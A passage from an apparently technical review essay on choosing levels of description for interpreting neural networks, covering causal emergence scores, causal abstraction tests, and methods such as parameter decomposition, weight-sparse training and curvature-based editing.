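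In one example, a chain with six states scores 0.63. Grouping the states into well-chosen pairs raises the score to 0.84, while another grouping with the same number of blocks lowers it to 0.13. Another chain has a source state, two states that form a cycle and two states where the chain ends up. Only five of its 52 possible groupings receive any credit, and the grouping into source, cycle and end states gets the most. A person would probably choose the same grouping, which is encouraging. However, Jansma and Hoel wrote down the transition probabilities of these small chains themselves, so they could build in the structure that the method later found.

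### High scores without closure

Neither version of the score measures whether a coarse description is closed. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that choosing the grouping with the highest effective information does not penalize a loss of closure.

The problem appears if we change the eight-state chain so that state 7 moves to state 8 half of the time and otherwise goes to one of the first seven states at random. Everything else stays the same. A description with three blocks (states 1 to 6, state 7, and state 8) is closed and has 0.67 bits of effective information. The old two-block description is no longer closed, because it gives a 7 percent chance of leaving block A, while the real probability is 50 percent from state 7 and zero from the other six states. Yet it scores higher, at 0.81 bits, and its lead is larger on the revised score, at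 0.81 to 0.42. Someone who picked the highest score would lose the distinction between state 7 and states 1 to 6, which matters most for predicting when the chain leaves A.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022) raise the related objection in *Causal Emergence* that Hoel's coarse variables make interventions ambiguous. In the altered chain, setting the system to A has no definite effect, because the result depends on which of the seven states one uses. Hoel's calculation averages over these states. Eberhardt and Lee also show that leaving variables out of a model before coarse-graining it can give a different result from leaving them out afterward.

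In the 2025 theory, Hoel deals with much of this by discarding inconsistent descriptions. He starts the chain in every possible state, follows it for five steps, and rejects a grouping if its forecasts differ at all from the full chain's behavior. This test would exclude the two-block description of the altered chain. Jansma and Hoel drop the requirement in their extension and report that it made no significant difference to their results. For trained networks it would probably make a large difference, because a strict test of closure would reject almost every interesting description. Researchers would need to decide how much inconsistency to allow in return for a higher score.

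Hoel argues that closure alone isn't enough either, since it identifies valid summaries without measuring what they add. One compromise is to keep only the descriptions that are closed or nearly closed, then rank them by score. Liu and Zhang recommend something similar, treating closure as a condition on a description's accuracy and the score as a separate matter.

However, the compromise still allows the unhelpful description from earlier, in which a network's macro state at every layer is "the output that will result". None of these papers discusses this case. The rule from one layer to the next is to copy the macro state, so determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0, which gives this closed description the maximum score of 1.

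### Deterministic layers and added noise

A forward pass, a single run of a network from input to output, is deterministic apart from small hardware effects, because the activations in one layer determine those in the next. The full description therefore already has a determinism of 1, so a coarser description can score higher only by reducing degeneracy.

For example, suppose a layer has three neurons that are each on or off, and each of the three neurons in the next layer turns on only if all three in the first layer are on. Seven of the eight states lead to "all off" and one leads to "all on". The effective information is again 0.54 bits, while a description that records only whether all three neurons are on scores 1 bit. Aaronson uses the same pattern, in which seven states lead to one, to make the objection about starting probabilities.

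In a deterministic network, causal emergence measures how often different states lead to the same result. A transformer may show little of it because its layers only add to the residual stream, so two streams that differ before a layer will usually still differ after it, if only slightly.

A more basic problem is that activations are nearly continuous. A neuron that copies its input exactly has an effective information of 2 bits if we sort the values into 4 bins and 8 bits if we use 256, and the score grows without limit as the bins get finer. To get a finite, meaningful score, researchers must choose a bin size or add noise, and this choice can determine which level scores highest.

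The following example is not from any of these papers. A neuron's activation is 0, 10, 11 or 12, and the next neuron multiplies it by a weight of 1. We round the result to the nearest of these four values. Then we add noise that, in each run, raises or lowers the weight by a fixed percentage with equal probability. At 20 percent noise, an activation of 11 becomes 8.8 or 13.2, which we round to 10 or 12. The table compares the effective information, in bits, of the full four-value description with that of a description that records only whether the neuron is off (0) or on (10, 11 or 12).

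| Weight noise | Four values | Off or on |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 1 |

The full description scores higher at 2 and 10 percent noise, and the on/off description scores higher at 20 percent. The network is the same in all three rows, with a weight of exactly 1, so it has not become coarser. The noise isn't part of the network's computation. A person chose the noise level, and that choice determined which description scored higher.

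A researcher could try many noise levels and look for a description that scores highest over a wide range. In this example, the on/off description scores highest whenever the noise is between 15 and 50 percent, because the gap between 0 and 10 is much larger than the gaps between 10, 11 and 12. Such a result would be evidence about a network, just as a large gap between eigenvalues would be. But it would depend on the network having well-separated groups of activations, which we could look for directly.

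### Measurements on trained networks

In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) measured effective information in small trained networks. One kind of network sorted iris flowers into three species and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The other recognized the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels and had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons. They trained three copies of each. To measure a layer, they set its neurons to independent random values and recorded the next layer's response. They repeated this ten million times, sorted the activations into bins, and calculated the mutual information between the two layers.

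Effective information changed most when the loss was falling fastest and was mostly flat once the networks had begun to overfit, improving on the training examples but not on new ones. Since the networks were deterministic, Marrow and colleagues replaced determinism with sensitivity, the total information that individual connections would transmit if each acted alone. Degeneracy is the part of this information that a layer loses because its connections overlap. In many cases, sensitivity rose early in training and degeneracy rose later. The layers of the digit networks also became more different from one another than those of the flower networks, perhaps because classifying digits was harder. When the researchers added unnecessary layers, those layers' sensitivity and degeneracy hardly changed during training.

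They also found that a larger weight doesn't always have a stronger causal effect. For a single connection into a neuron with a sigmoid function, which squeezes any input to between 0 and 1, effective information was highest at a weight of about 2.72. Above that, most inputs push the output close to its limit, so changing the input makes less difference. Ranking weights by size alone can therefore be misleading.

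But the experiment did not test for causal emergence, because Marrow and colleagues never compared a layer's score with the score of a coarser description of the same layer. They varied the number of bins only to check the measurement. For a single connection, more bins raised the values but did not change the shape of the curve. We still don't know whether groups of neurons, or directions, would have scored higher than individual neurons in these networks.

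Setting neurons to independent random values also raises Aaronson's objection in a more practical form. A trained network's activations are strongly related to one another, so most random combinations never occur in use. GPT-2 also behaves differently around artificial activations, where it has no plateaus. A score based on random settings could therefore mostly describe behavior the network never shows. Using activations from real inputs would avoid this, but the score would then depend on the data as well as the network. Hoel rejects this choice for causal questions because he thinks the strength of a cause shouldn't depend on how often the cause occurs.

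More recent work on causal emergence has not closed this gap. Hoel mentions interpretability and AI safety as possible applications of the 2025 theory, but applies it only to small Markov chains. Jansma and Hoel likewise leave larger systems to future work. Some researchers train neural networks to find good coarse-grainings of data, such as brain scans, but they don't try to explain the networks themselves.

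### The cost of searching

Applications are lacking partly because the scores take so much computation. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the number of ways to group those states grows even faster. Three on/off neurons have 8 states and 4,140 possible groupings, while four have 16 states and about 10 billion. Jansma and Hoel checked every grouping for chains of up to eight states. For larger ones, they used a method that starts from the full description and repeatedly makes promising merges. They ran it on systems with 40 states, which is fewer than the 64 states of six on/off neurons.

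Even scoring a single description is difficult. With eight bins per neuron, a layer of six neurons has 262,144 states, so ten million samples cover each state about 38 times on average. A layer of 25 neurons has about 4 × 10²² states, so ten million samples would rarely repeat a state. Even with only two bins per neuron, a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹ states. Marrow and colleagues found that ten million samples were enough for layers up to six neurons wide, but warn that wider layers may need many more.

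Liu and Zhang describe a way to measure emergence without searching through groupings of states. Their measure is based on how nearly reversible a system is, meaning how well one could run it backward, and it uses the singular values of the table of transition probabilities. For Hoel's eight-state chain, two of these values are 1 and six are 0, so their average is 0.25. Discarding the zeros raises the average to 1, and this increase of 0.75 is the degree of emergence. The number of nonzero values also matches the number of blocks in the best description. Finding the blocks requires a further step of grouping states with similar transition probabilities.

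In less tidy systems, someone has to choose a cutoff below which singular values are discarded. If the values decline gradually, without a gap, the result depends on that cutoff, as it does for the eigenvalues of a network's loss. The shortcut removes the search, but it still needs the whole table of transition probabilities, with a row for every state. For thirty on/off neurons, the table would have about a billion rows.

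Another group of methods measures synergy, which is information that several parts carry together but none carries alone. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) reviews this approach. The simplest example is a result that is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1. The two bits together determine the result, but either one alone gives no information about it. Under this approach, a large-scale variable is emergent if it predicts the future in a way that no individual part can. Such a variable can still be unhelpful, like the odd-or-even bit in the earlier cellular automaton, which is an extreme case of synergy.

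Both approaches are also limited as guides to choosing which units to interpret. Effective information depends only on which states a description groups together, so it can't distinguish between two sets of variables that define the same groups. If rotating the axes of the residual stream changes the measured score, the change comes from moving the bins, not from the network having preferred directions. Synergy does depend on the variables, but a researcher has to choose the parts before measuring it.

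## Testing a proposed level by intervention

Researchers can test whether a network works the way a description implies by setting any of its activations to any value and observing what follows. This is a more direct check than a causal emergence score, which can be high even if the description is wrong. Such tests are good at rejecting wrong explanations but much less good at identifying a single right one.

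### Intervening and mapping in either order

The tests look for a relation called causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose as a common language for interpretability methods. It involves a network, a high-level model and a map τ. The high-level model is an algorithm whose variables a person can understand, and τ turns the network's states into values of those variables. Let N(μ) be the state of the network after an intervention μ, which sets some activations to chosen values. Let H(ν) be the state of the high-level model after the matching intervention ν on its variables. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if

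τ(N(μ)) = H(ν)

for every matching pair of interventions. Intervening on the network and then mapping the result must give the same answer as mapping the intervention and then carrying it out on the high-level model. This is close to causal closure, except that the macro state now consists of separate variables that one can set one at a time.

Geiger and colleagues prove that every map of this kind combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values of a variable. Their example is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

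Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  output = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃)

The simplified model drops Y₃, merges Y₁ and Y₂ into one variable, and reduces that variable to a single bit that records which number is larger. It outputs x₁ or x₂ depending on the bit, so its output is correct for every ordinary input.

Geiger and colleagues present this model as a valid abstraction, but it fails under intervention. For the inputs 5 and 2, the three activations are 3, 0 and 7, and the output is 5. We then replace Y₁ and Y₂ with 8 and 0, their values for the inputs 9 and 1. The bit stays the same, so the high-level model still outputs 5, but the network outputs 7.5. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the difference between the inputs, which the bit leaves out.

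### Adding three numbers

An interchange intervention replaces activations with ones from another input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes s = x + y, stores s at some location, and then adds z.

To test this, we run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save the activations at that location. Then we run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and replace the activations there with the saved ones. If the location stores x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the location has no effect, 9 that it stores only x, and 15 that it stores the whole sum.

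A single match could be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. A source such as (2, 1, 6), which has the same s as the base input, 3, tests whether the network uses any detail at that location that s leaves out. If it doesn't, the swap should leave the output at 6, even if the activations for 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 differ.

The variable may not be stored in a single neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons, h₁ = s + 2z and h₂ = z, and the output is h₁ − h₂. The base input gives 9 and 3, and the source gives 21 and 6. Replacing only h₁ with its source value produces 21 − 3 = 18 instead of the predicted 12, so the hypothesis fails for that neuron. But h₁ − 2h₂ always equals s, so we can rewrite the layer in terms of h₁ − 2h₂ and h₂, change the first from 3 to its source value of 9, and convert back. Now h₁ is 15, h₂ is still 3, and the output is 12. In real networks, researchers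 usually train a map to find suitable directions.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

IIA = (swaps with matching outputs) / (all swaps)

If the source and base inputs are always identical, this is just ordinary accuracy.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* also compares two trained networks on a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another. One, based on the language model BERT, got 88 percent right, and its activations partly matched the steps of a logical algorithm for the task. The other got 46 percent right and showed no such structure. An interchange test can therefore give a negative result, at least when the maps are simple.

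### Many explanations for one small network

An explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for alternative explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation of this network consists of simple logic gates that together compute XOR, plus a statement of which neurons carry out each gate.

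A search for circuits found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. The circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations of their neurons as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. A second search started from only two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms passed, although they compute XOR through different steps.

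As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit search, and fewer than 2 percent did in the algorithm search. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

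These counts probably overstate the problem for large models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added to them, so there are few cases that could expose a wrong explanation. The 159 matches involve just two algorithms, so many of the explanations differ only in where they locate the same algorithm. Training a network on several gates at once significantly reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model uses the same weights for far more tasks, which may rule out many more explanations. Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to demonstrate it.

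### Maps that do the computing themselves

The XOR experiments matched gates to groups of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow the map to transform each layer's activations in any reversible way. They prove that any algorithm for a task then passes every interchange test on any network, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
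- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

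The second and third conditions suggest why the result is true. If no two inputs share the same activations, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activations and calculate any variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, it can set the activations to values that make the remaining layers produce the required output. So the computation happens in the map, much as it does when the macro state is "the output that will result".

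To test whether such maps can be learned, they trained small reversible networks as the nonlinear maps. The main task takes two pairs of objects as input, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, this algorithm's interchange accuracy dropped substantially at the third layer of a trained network, which might suggest that the results of the two checks were no longer available there. With nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared. Nonlinear maps even reached more than 80 percent interchange accuracy on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

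In the language model experiments, a model had to pick the right one of two names. The algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. Among Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, the two smallest did not learn the task even with full training. Yet with nonlinear maps, the algorithm matched randomly initialized models of every size almost perfectly.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. However, one algorithm for the equality task stayed near 50 percent, roughly chance, with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their nonlinear map being too small. Training can evidently fail to find a perfect map even when one exists.

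### Ways to rule out bad maps

The simplest remedy is to restrict the map, usually to linear functions. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a large nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. This favors linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. The accuracy of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task, and there is evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Restricting the map therefore assumes something about how the network stores information, which is what someone choosing a level of description is trying to find out.

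Another remedy is to require that the map work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. Testing on new cases is probably the more promising remedy, because it penalizes memorization without assuming linearity. But the result depends on which cases the researcher holds back, since the maps did generalize to new examples when the names were familiar.

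One could also accept several explanations as valid. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that classical mechanics has two standard formulations that posit different quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be able to use any explanation that passes the tests. Accepting several explanations is less helpful for choosing units, because explanations that pass can assign the same step to different neurons.

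Stricter tests might also reduce the number of explanations that pass. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs and doesn't check whether the neurons an explanation leaves out are irrelevant.

### Ten systems with known explanations

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested which metrics can tell valid explanations from invalid ones. They assembled ten simulated systems that already have accepted high-level explanations:

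- a gas of particles
- predators and prey
- heat flow in one dimension
- heat flow in two dimensions
- a magnet
- a network of genes from the fruit fly embryo
- an adder made of logic gates
- a smaller adder made of transistors
- the MOS 6502 processor
- a transformer that a compiler built from a short sorting program

They wrote each map by hand and then introduced faults into the system, the map or the explanation. For example, one invalid explanation of the logic-gate adder replaced XOR with OR, and one faulty 6502 had a bit of its main register stuck at zero.

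The study tested more than thirty metrics. Some compare the outputs of the system and the explanation in normal operation, while others compare how sensitive the outputs are to each input, measure information, or compare the results of interventions. A good metric had to give an error of at most 0.10 to a valid explanation and at least 0.15 to an invalid one. Metrics based on causal abstraction were consistently best at separating the two.

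The metrics described for the benchmark include neither effective information nor any other causal emergence score, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about Hoel's theory. It includes two scores based on the information bottleneck, which favors descriptions that compress the input while keeping what is relevant to the output. Both performed poorly, giving high errors even to valid explanations.

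The team's own metric is the Causal Abstraction Error, or CAE:

CAE = average of D(H(ν), τ(N(μ)))

N is now any detailed system, and D measures how far apart the two results are. The error is the average of D over many random interventions. To choose an intervention, one can start from a high-level value and randomly pick a detailed state that maps to it, or start from a detailed state and map it to a high-level value. A perfect explanation has zero error either way. Some earlier measures used the worst case, which is harder to estimate, though an average can hide a rare failure.

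Unlike interchange intervention accuracy, CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. Suppose a system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while a false explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, and their outputs still agree after any interchange of m, so the false explanation has perfect interchange intervention accuracy. CAE detects the error because it also compares the values of m.

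CAE also differs in that some of its interventions overwrite the unmapped variables, which the explanation leaves out, with random values. The high-level model has no counterpart for these variables, so its prediction stays the same, and any resulting change in the mapped variables counts as an error.

In one experiment, randomizing unmapped variables exposes an error that setting them to zero would miss. The explanation is that x determines m and m determines y, but the real system computes y = m OR (a XOR b), where a and b are unmapped and normally 0. In normal operation a XOR b is therefore 0 and the explanation is right, so deleting a and b by setting them to zero would reveal nothing. If we set both at random, they differ half the time, and y is then 1 even when m is 0. If m is also random, the explanation fails in a quarter of the tests.

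This was one of six small systems that Méloux and colleagues designed to expose particular mistakes. Only CAE detected the mistakes in all six. Without the random changes to unmapped variables, it missed the backup path and a hidden influence on the number of prey. Interchange intervention accuracy detected the mistakes in only two of the six.

### How far the benchmark goes

For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation almost every time, but rare mistakes take more. In one test with the sorting transformer, the false explanation was wrong only when the first item in the list was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a mistake that appears in a fraction p of tests, you need about 3/p tests. That means about 30 tests for a mistake that appears one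 time in ten, and about three million for one that appears once in a million.

The error can also indicate where a level of description stops working. Méloux and colleagues compared the ideal gas law, which ignores forces between particles, with the Van der Waals equation, which corrects for them. Both use only pressure, volume and temperature. At low density, both had errors of around 0.05 or less. As density increased, the ideal gas law failed first, and the Van der Waals equation eventually failed too.

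Only one of the ten systems is a neural network, the sorting transformer, and it was compiled rather than trained. The benchmark also didn't require anyone to discover a level. In the 6502, for example, the transistor, gate and instruction simulations all share the same register values, so the map copies them. The metric might therefore not have helped Jonas and Kording find these levels, even though it can confirm them.

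The unhelpful closed description from earlier, "the output that will result", would also get a perfect CAE score, because it maps every layer as a whole and so leaves no variables unmapped. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE evaluates an already proposed explanation and can't by itself rule out contrived maps.

### Disturbing what the explanation leaves out

Saying that a network's fine detail doesn't matter means that the outcome would stay the same if everything else changed but the variables in the description kept their values. Changing the unmapped variables tests this claim. Swapping between detailed states that map to the same high-level value, such as 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 when that value is the sum, tests it for detail within the mapped variables.

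Adding noise to all the weights can give a different result from setting an internal variable directly. Suppose a network's output is m + 5a − 5b, where a and b are 0 for all ordinary inputs, and an explanation mentions only m. Noise in the weights on a and b has no effect on the output, because those weights multiply zero. But setting a to 1 raises the output by 5, so the explanation leaves out a variable that can affect the output.

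Now suppose the output is 1,000 times m, and the layer also has an activation c that nothing uses. An explanation can safely leave out c, even though a 1 percent error in the weight changes the output by 10 times m, which might make the network seem to depend on fine detail. Weight noise changes the rules that link the mapped variables, so any damage it does isn't evidence that the omitted variables matter.

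Randomizing unmapped variables can make even a correct explanation fail. The wires inside an adder, for example, are not mapped to any high-level variable, but they carry out the steps that the explanation summarizes. Méloux and colleagues class such parts as internal and do not disturb them. Most of the ten systems had no other unmapped variables, so the evidence that disturbing unmapped variables helps comes mainly from the backup path and the hidden influence on prey.

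Deciding which parts are internal and which are irrelevant is much harder in a language model. An explanation of why GPT-2 writes "Mary" and not "John" leaves out almost the whole network, including parts the model needs to write any name. Randomizing everything it leaves out would ruin the output even if the explanation were correct. Researchers therefore have to specify which omitted parts should have no effect, and on what.

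Random values can also put a system into states it never normally reaches. This happened in one of the six designed experiments, where disturbing the unmapped variables raised the error of the valid explanation and made the invalid one harder to detect. The problem could easily be worse in language models, since GPT-2 has no activation plateaus around artificial activations. Using activations from other real inputs should help, although combining them might still produce an unnatural state.

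### Comparing explanations presupposes a level

If a small model and a large one work in the same way, researchers could study the small one and apply the explanation to both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to detect such matches without first finding the explanation. It treats two explanations as equivalent if both fit the same set of networks. To compare two models, Sun and Toneva create variants of each by changing parts that don't affect the behavior in question. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The congruity score is near 1 if the two models can't be told apart this way and near 0 if they can.

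They tested the score on transformers that determine whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built 100 variants for each of six methods, four based on sorting the list and two on counting. Congruity was high between variants of the same method. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

Those four methods are the same if the explanation is "sort the list, then compare it with the right answer", but some of them differ if it also specifies whether the sorting is ascending or descending. An intermediate score of 0.43 isn't enough to choose between these levels of description.

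In Sun and Toneva's framework, an interpretation always depends on a chosen level, and they argue that defining equivalence without one leads to absurd results. They illustrate this dependence with two extremes. At one extreme, every detail of a circuit is part of the explanation, so only an identical circuit has the same explanation. At the other, the explanation consists only of the output, so all networks that behave the same way share it.

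The method doesn't require researchers to specify a level, but they still choose one implicitly. They have to decide which parts of a model lie outside the circuit, and they compare activations in a way that ignores any difference a linear map can remove.

On the task of choosing between two names, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, it is enough to interpret the Pythia model with 160 million weights instead of the one with 2.8 billion. They also cite an earlier finding that larger models' circuits need more components to carry out the same algorithm, so their conclusion may hold for the algorithm, but a list of the small model's attention heads would not explain the large model.

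## Finding units by compressing the network

Before an intervention can test an explanation, someone has to choose the units the explanation is made of. Several research groups now try to find those units by compression. They look for the smallest set of parts that reproduces what a network does, usually by checking which parts they can remove without changing the output. Most of them check this separately for each input, which makes better use of the network's tolerance to changes than averaging the effect of weight noise. A part that the network needs for only one input in a thousand hardly affects the average, but it has a clear effect on that input.

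### Splitting the weights into components

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a network doesn't use all of its stored knowledge on every input. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in several neurons across several layers, there should be a direction in weight space for that fact. Changing the weights along that direction would alter the model's output for text about the color of the sky but not for other text.

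They therefore try to split a network's weights into such directions, the parameter components described earlier. The components should add up to the original weights, and the network should use only a few of them for any one input. Each component should also be simple, meaning it covers few layers and has low rank. A rank-one table of weights is the simplest kind because it reads from one direction and writes to one direction.

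In the pentagon network, W splits naturally into five tables, each with one arrow and zeros elsewhere. When only the first input is on, the table with the first arrow gives the same output as W. Standard ways of factoring a matrix can't produce this split, because they give at most two pieces when a matrix has only two rows, as W does.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* presents attribution-based parameter decomposition, which alternates between two steps. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for a given input, then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components and adjusts them to match the original output. Further penalties keep the sum of the components close to the original weights and each component's rank low. On a trained network like the pentagon one, the components pointed almost exactly along the arrows but were about 11 percent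 too short.

A harder test used a network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, so the functions had to share neurons. The method found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues deleted half the components but kept the one for a given input, the output for that input hardly changed. When they deleted that component as well, the error rose sharply. Some components also partly handled a second function.

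This method is expensive because every component is as large as the whole network, and someone has to choose k in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoid both problems. They write each table of weights as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Here V_c is the direction that piece c reads and U_c is the direction it writes. For each input, a small auxiliary network predicts the importance g_c of the piece, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

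m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays fully on, while a piece with importance 0 can end up anywhere between off and fully on. Training rewards pieces that reproduce the original output under these random multipliers, and it penalizes importance. A piece should therefore get a high importance only if turning it down would change the output.

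The multipliers are random because deleting all the unimportant pieces together can be misleading. Suppose two pieces add 3 and −3 to the output. Deleting both changes nothing, so a method that always deleted them together could label both unimportant. Random multipliers of 0.9 and 0.2 would shift the output by 2.1, which shows that the pieces matter. Random multipliers also reveal backups, as in the earlier example of two equal activations that back each other up. There they lower the output to two-thirds on average, so training has to mark one of the two activations as important. Marking either one is enough, so the choice could differ between runs.

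On the pentagon-type network, the new pieces matched the arrows in direction and came within 1 percent of their length. But the two methods gave different results for the network with 50 neurons. Both split the neurons' incoming weights into 100 pieces, one per function. The older method split the outgoing weights the same way, while the newer one produced 50 pieces that switch on together and amount to a single large component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the older result was wrong because of a poor choice of k, but their own result also depended on a setting. When they penalized importance too heavily, the large component broke up into about 100 pieces. Researchers had designed this network themselves and still hadn't been sure of the right answer.

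### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues made two main changes to the stochastic method for the language model with 67 million weights described earlier. Training also searched for the multipliers that do the most damage, and an extra penalty on how often each piece was active made unrelated functions less likely to share a piece. The researchers allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but the finished decomposition used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these mattered at any one token position.

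The number of pieces in use doesn't seem to depend on the number allowed. When the researchers allowed between half and four times the original number, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in regular use every time. They compared this with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP using a sparse set of features. Transcoders used nearly all the features they were allowed, often by splitting a broad feature into narrow ones. Parameter decomposition discourages such splitting because random multipliers would often switch on several of the narrow copies together and spoil the output.

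In an announcement carried by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the team calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale on models people care about. That seems optimistic, since the largest model in the method's published tests has four layers. A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' forum post also says the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token.

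### Training a network with few connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to divide into parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

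They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss. A circuit's nodes are neurons and single channels for reading, writing or attention, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The search learns an on/off switch for every node and freezes each deleted node at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss on Python code.

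The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. An early MLP has one neuron that responds to any opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. These two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections in total, so a person could check all of them. Other circuits are messier. The parts that count nested brackets have 283 connections, even after the researchers simplified the circuit by hand.

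Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match frontier models. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero simplifies the circuits but makes the model less capable. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improves both simplicity and capability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies the same kind of training to transformers with about 416 million weights, but only 90 percent of the weights in its sparsest model are zero.

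### Removing directions with low curvature

Curvature provides a ranking of weight directions without training any auxiliary network. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used it to edit OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. For a table of weights W in an MLP, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients of the loss coming back. Let v_j be the main directions of the activations, with strengths μ_j, and let u_i be the main directions of the gradients, with strengths λ_i. The weights can then be written as

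W = Σ_{i,j} C_{ij} u_i v_jᵀ

and the curvature of each term is about λ_i μ_j. If the λs are 10 and 1 and the μs are 5 and 1, the four terms have curvatures of 50, 10, 5 and 1. The researchers kept terms from the top until these made up 60 percent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. In this example, only the first term would survive. They did this to two tables in each of three later layers.

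| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Math | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit raised perplexity only from 19.0 to 22.8. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edit hurt recall of rare facts most. The score for naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent, while the score for naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

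Merullo and colleagues explain this by averaging. Each memorized passage is very sensitive to certain directions, but these differ from passage to passage. Each direction's curvature is therefore low when averaged over all passages, as with the rare trigger phrase in the earlier example. Directions with moderate curvature on every passage rank far higher.

This result is evidence against trying to find the right units by discarding whatever tolerates noise. The deleted directions were among those where noise does the least damage on average, and the model rarely used them, but it needed them for arithmetic and rare facts. Deletion is a much larger change than weight noise, though, so the experiment doesn't show that tolerable noise would cause the same losses. It is also unclear whether the model had memorized its sums or whether exact calculation depends on narrow directions.

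Curvature may not be a special way of dividing up the weights, either. Deleting the directions with the smallest singular values suppressed recitation in the language model about as well as the curvature method did. In an image classifier that had memorized wrong labels, the curvature method raised accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 percent, while the singular value method raised it only to 67.8. Both methods divide the weights along perpendicular directions, so neither can match the five arrows of the pentagon.

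### Counting the bits in a set of features

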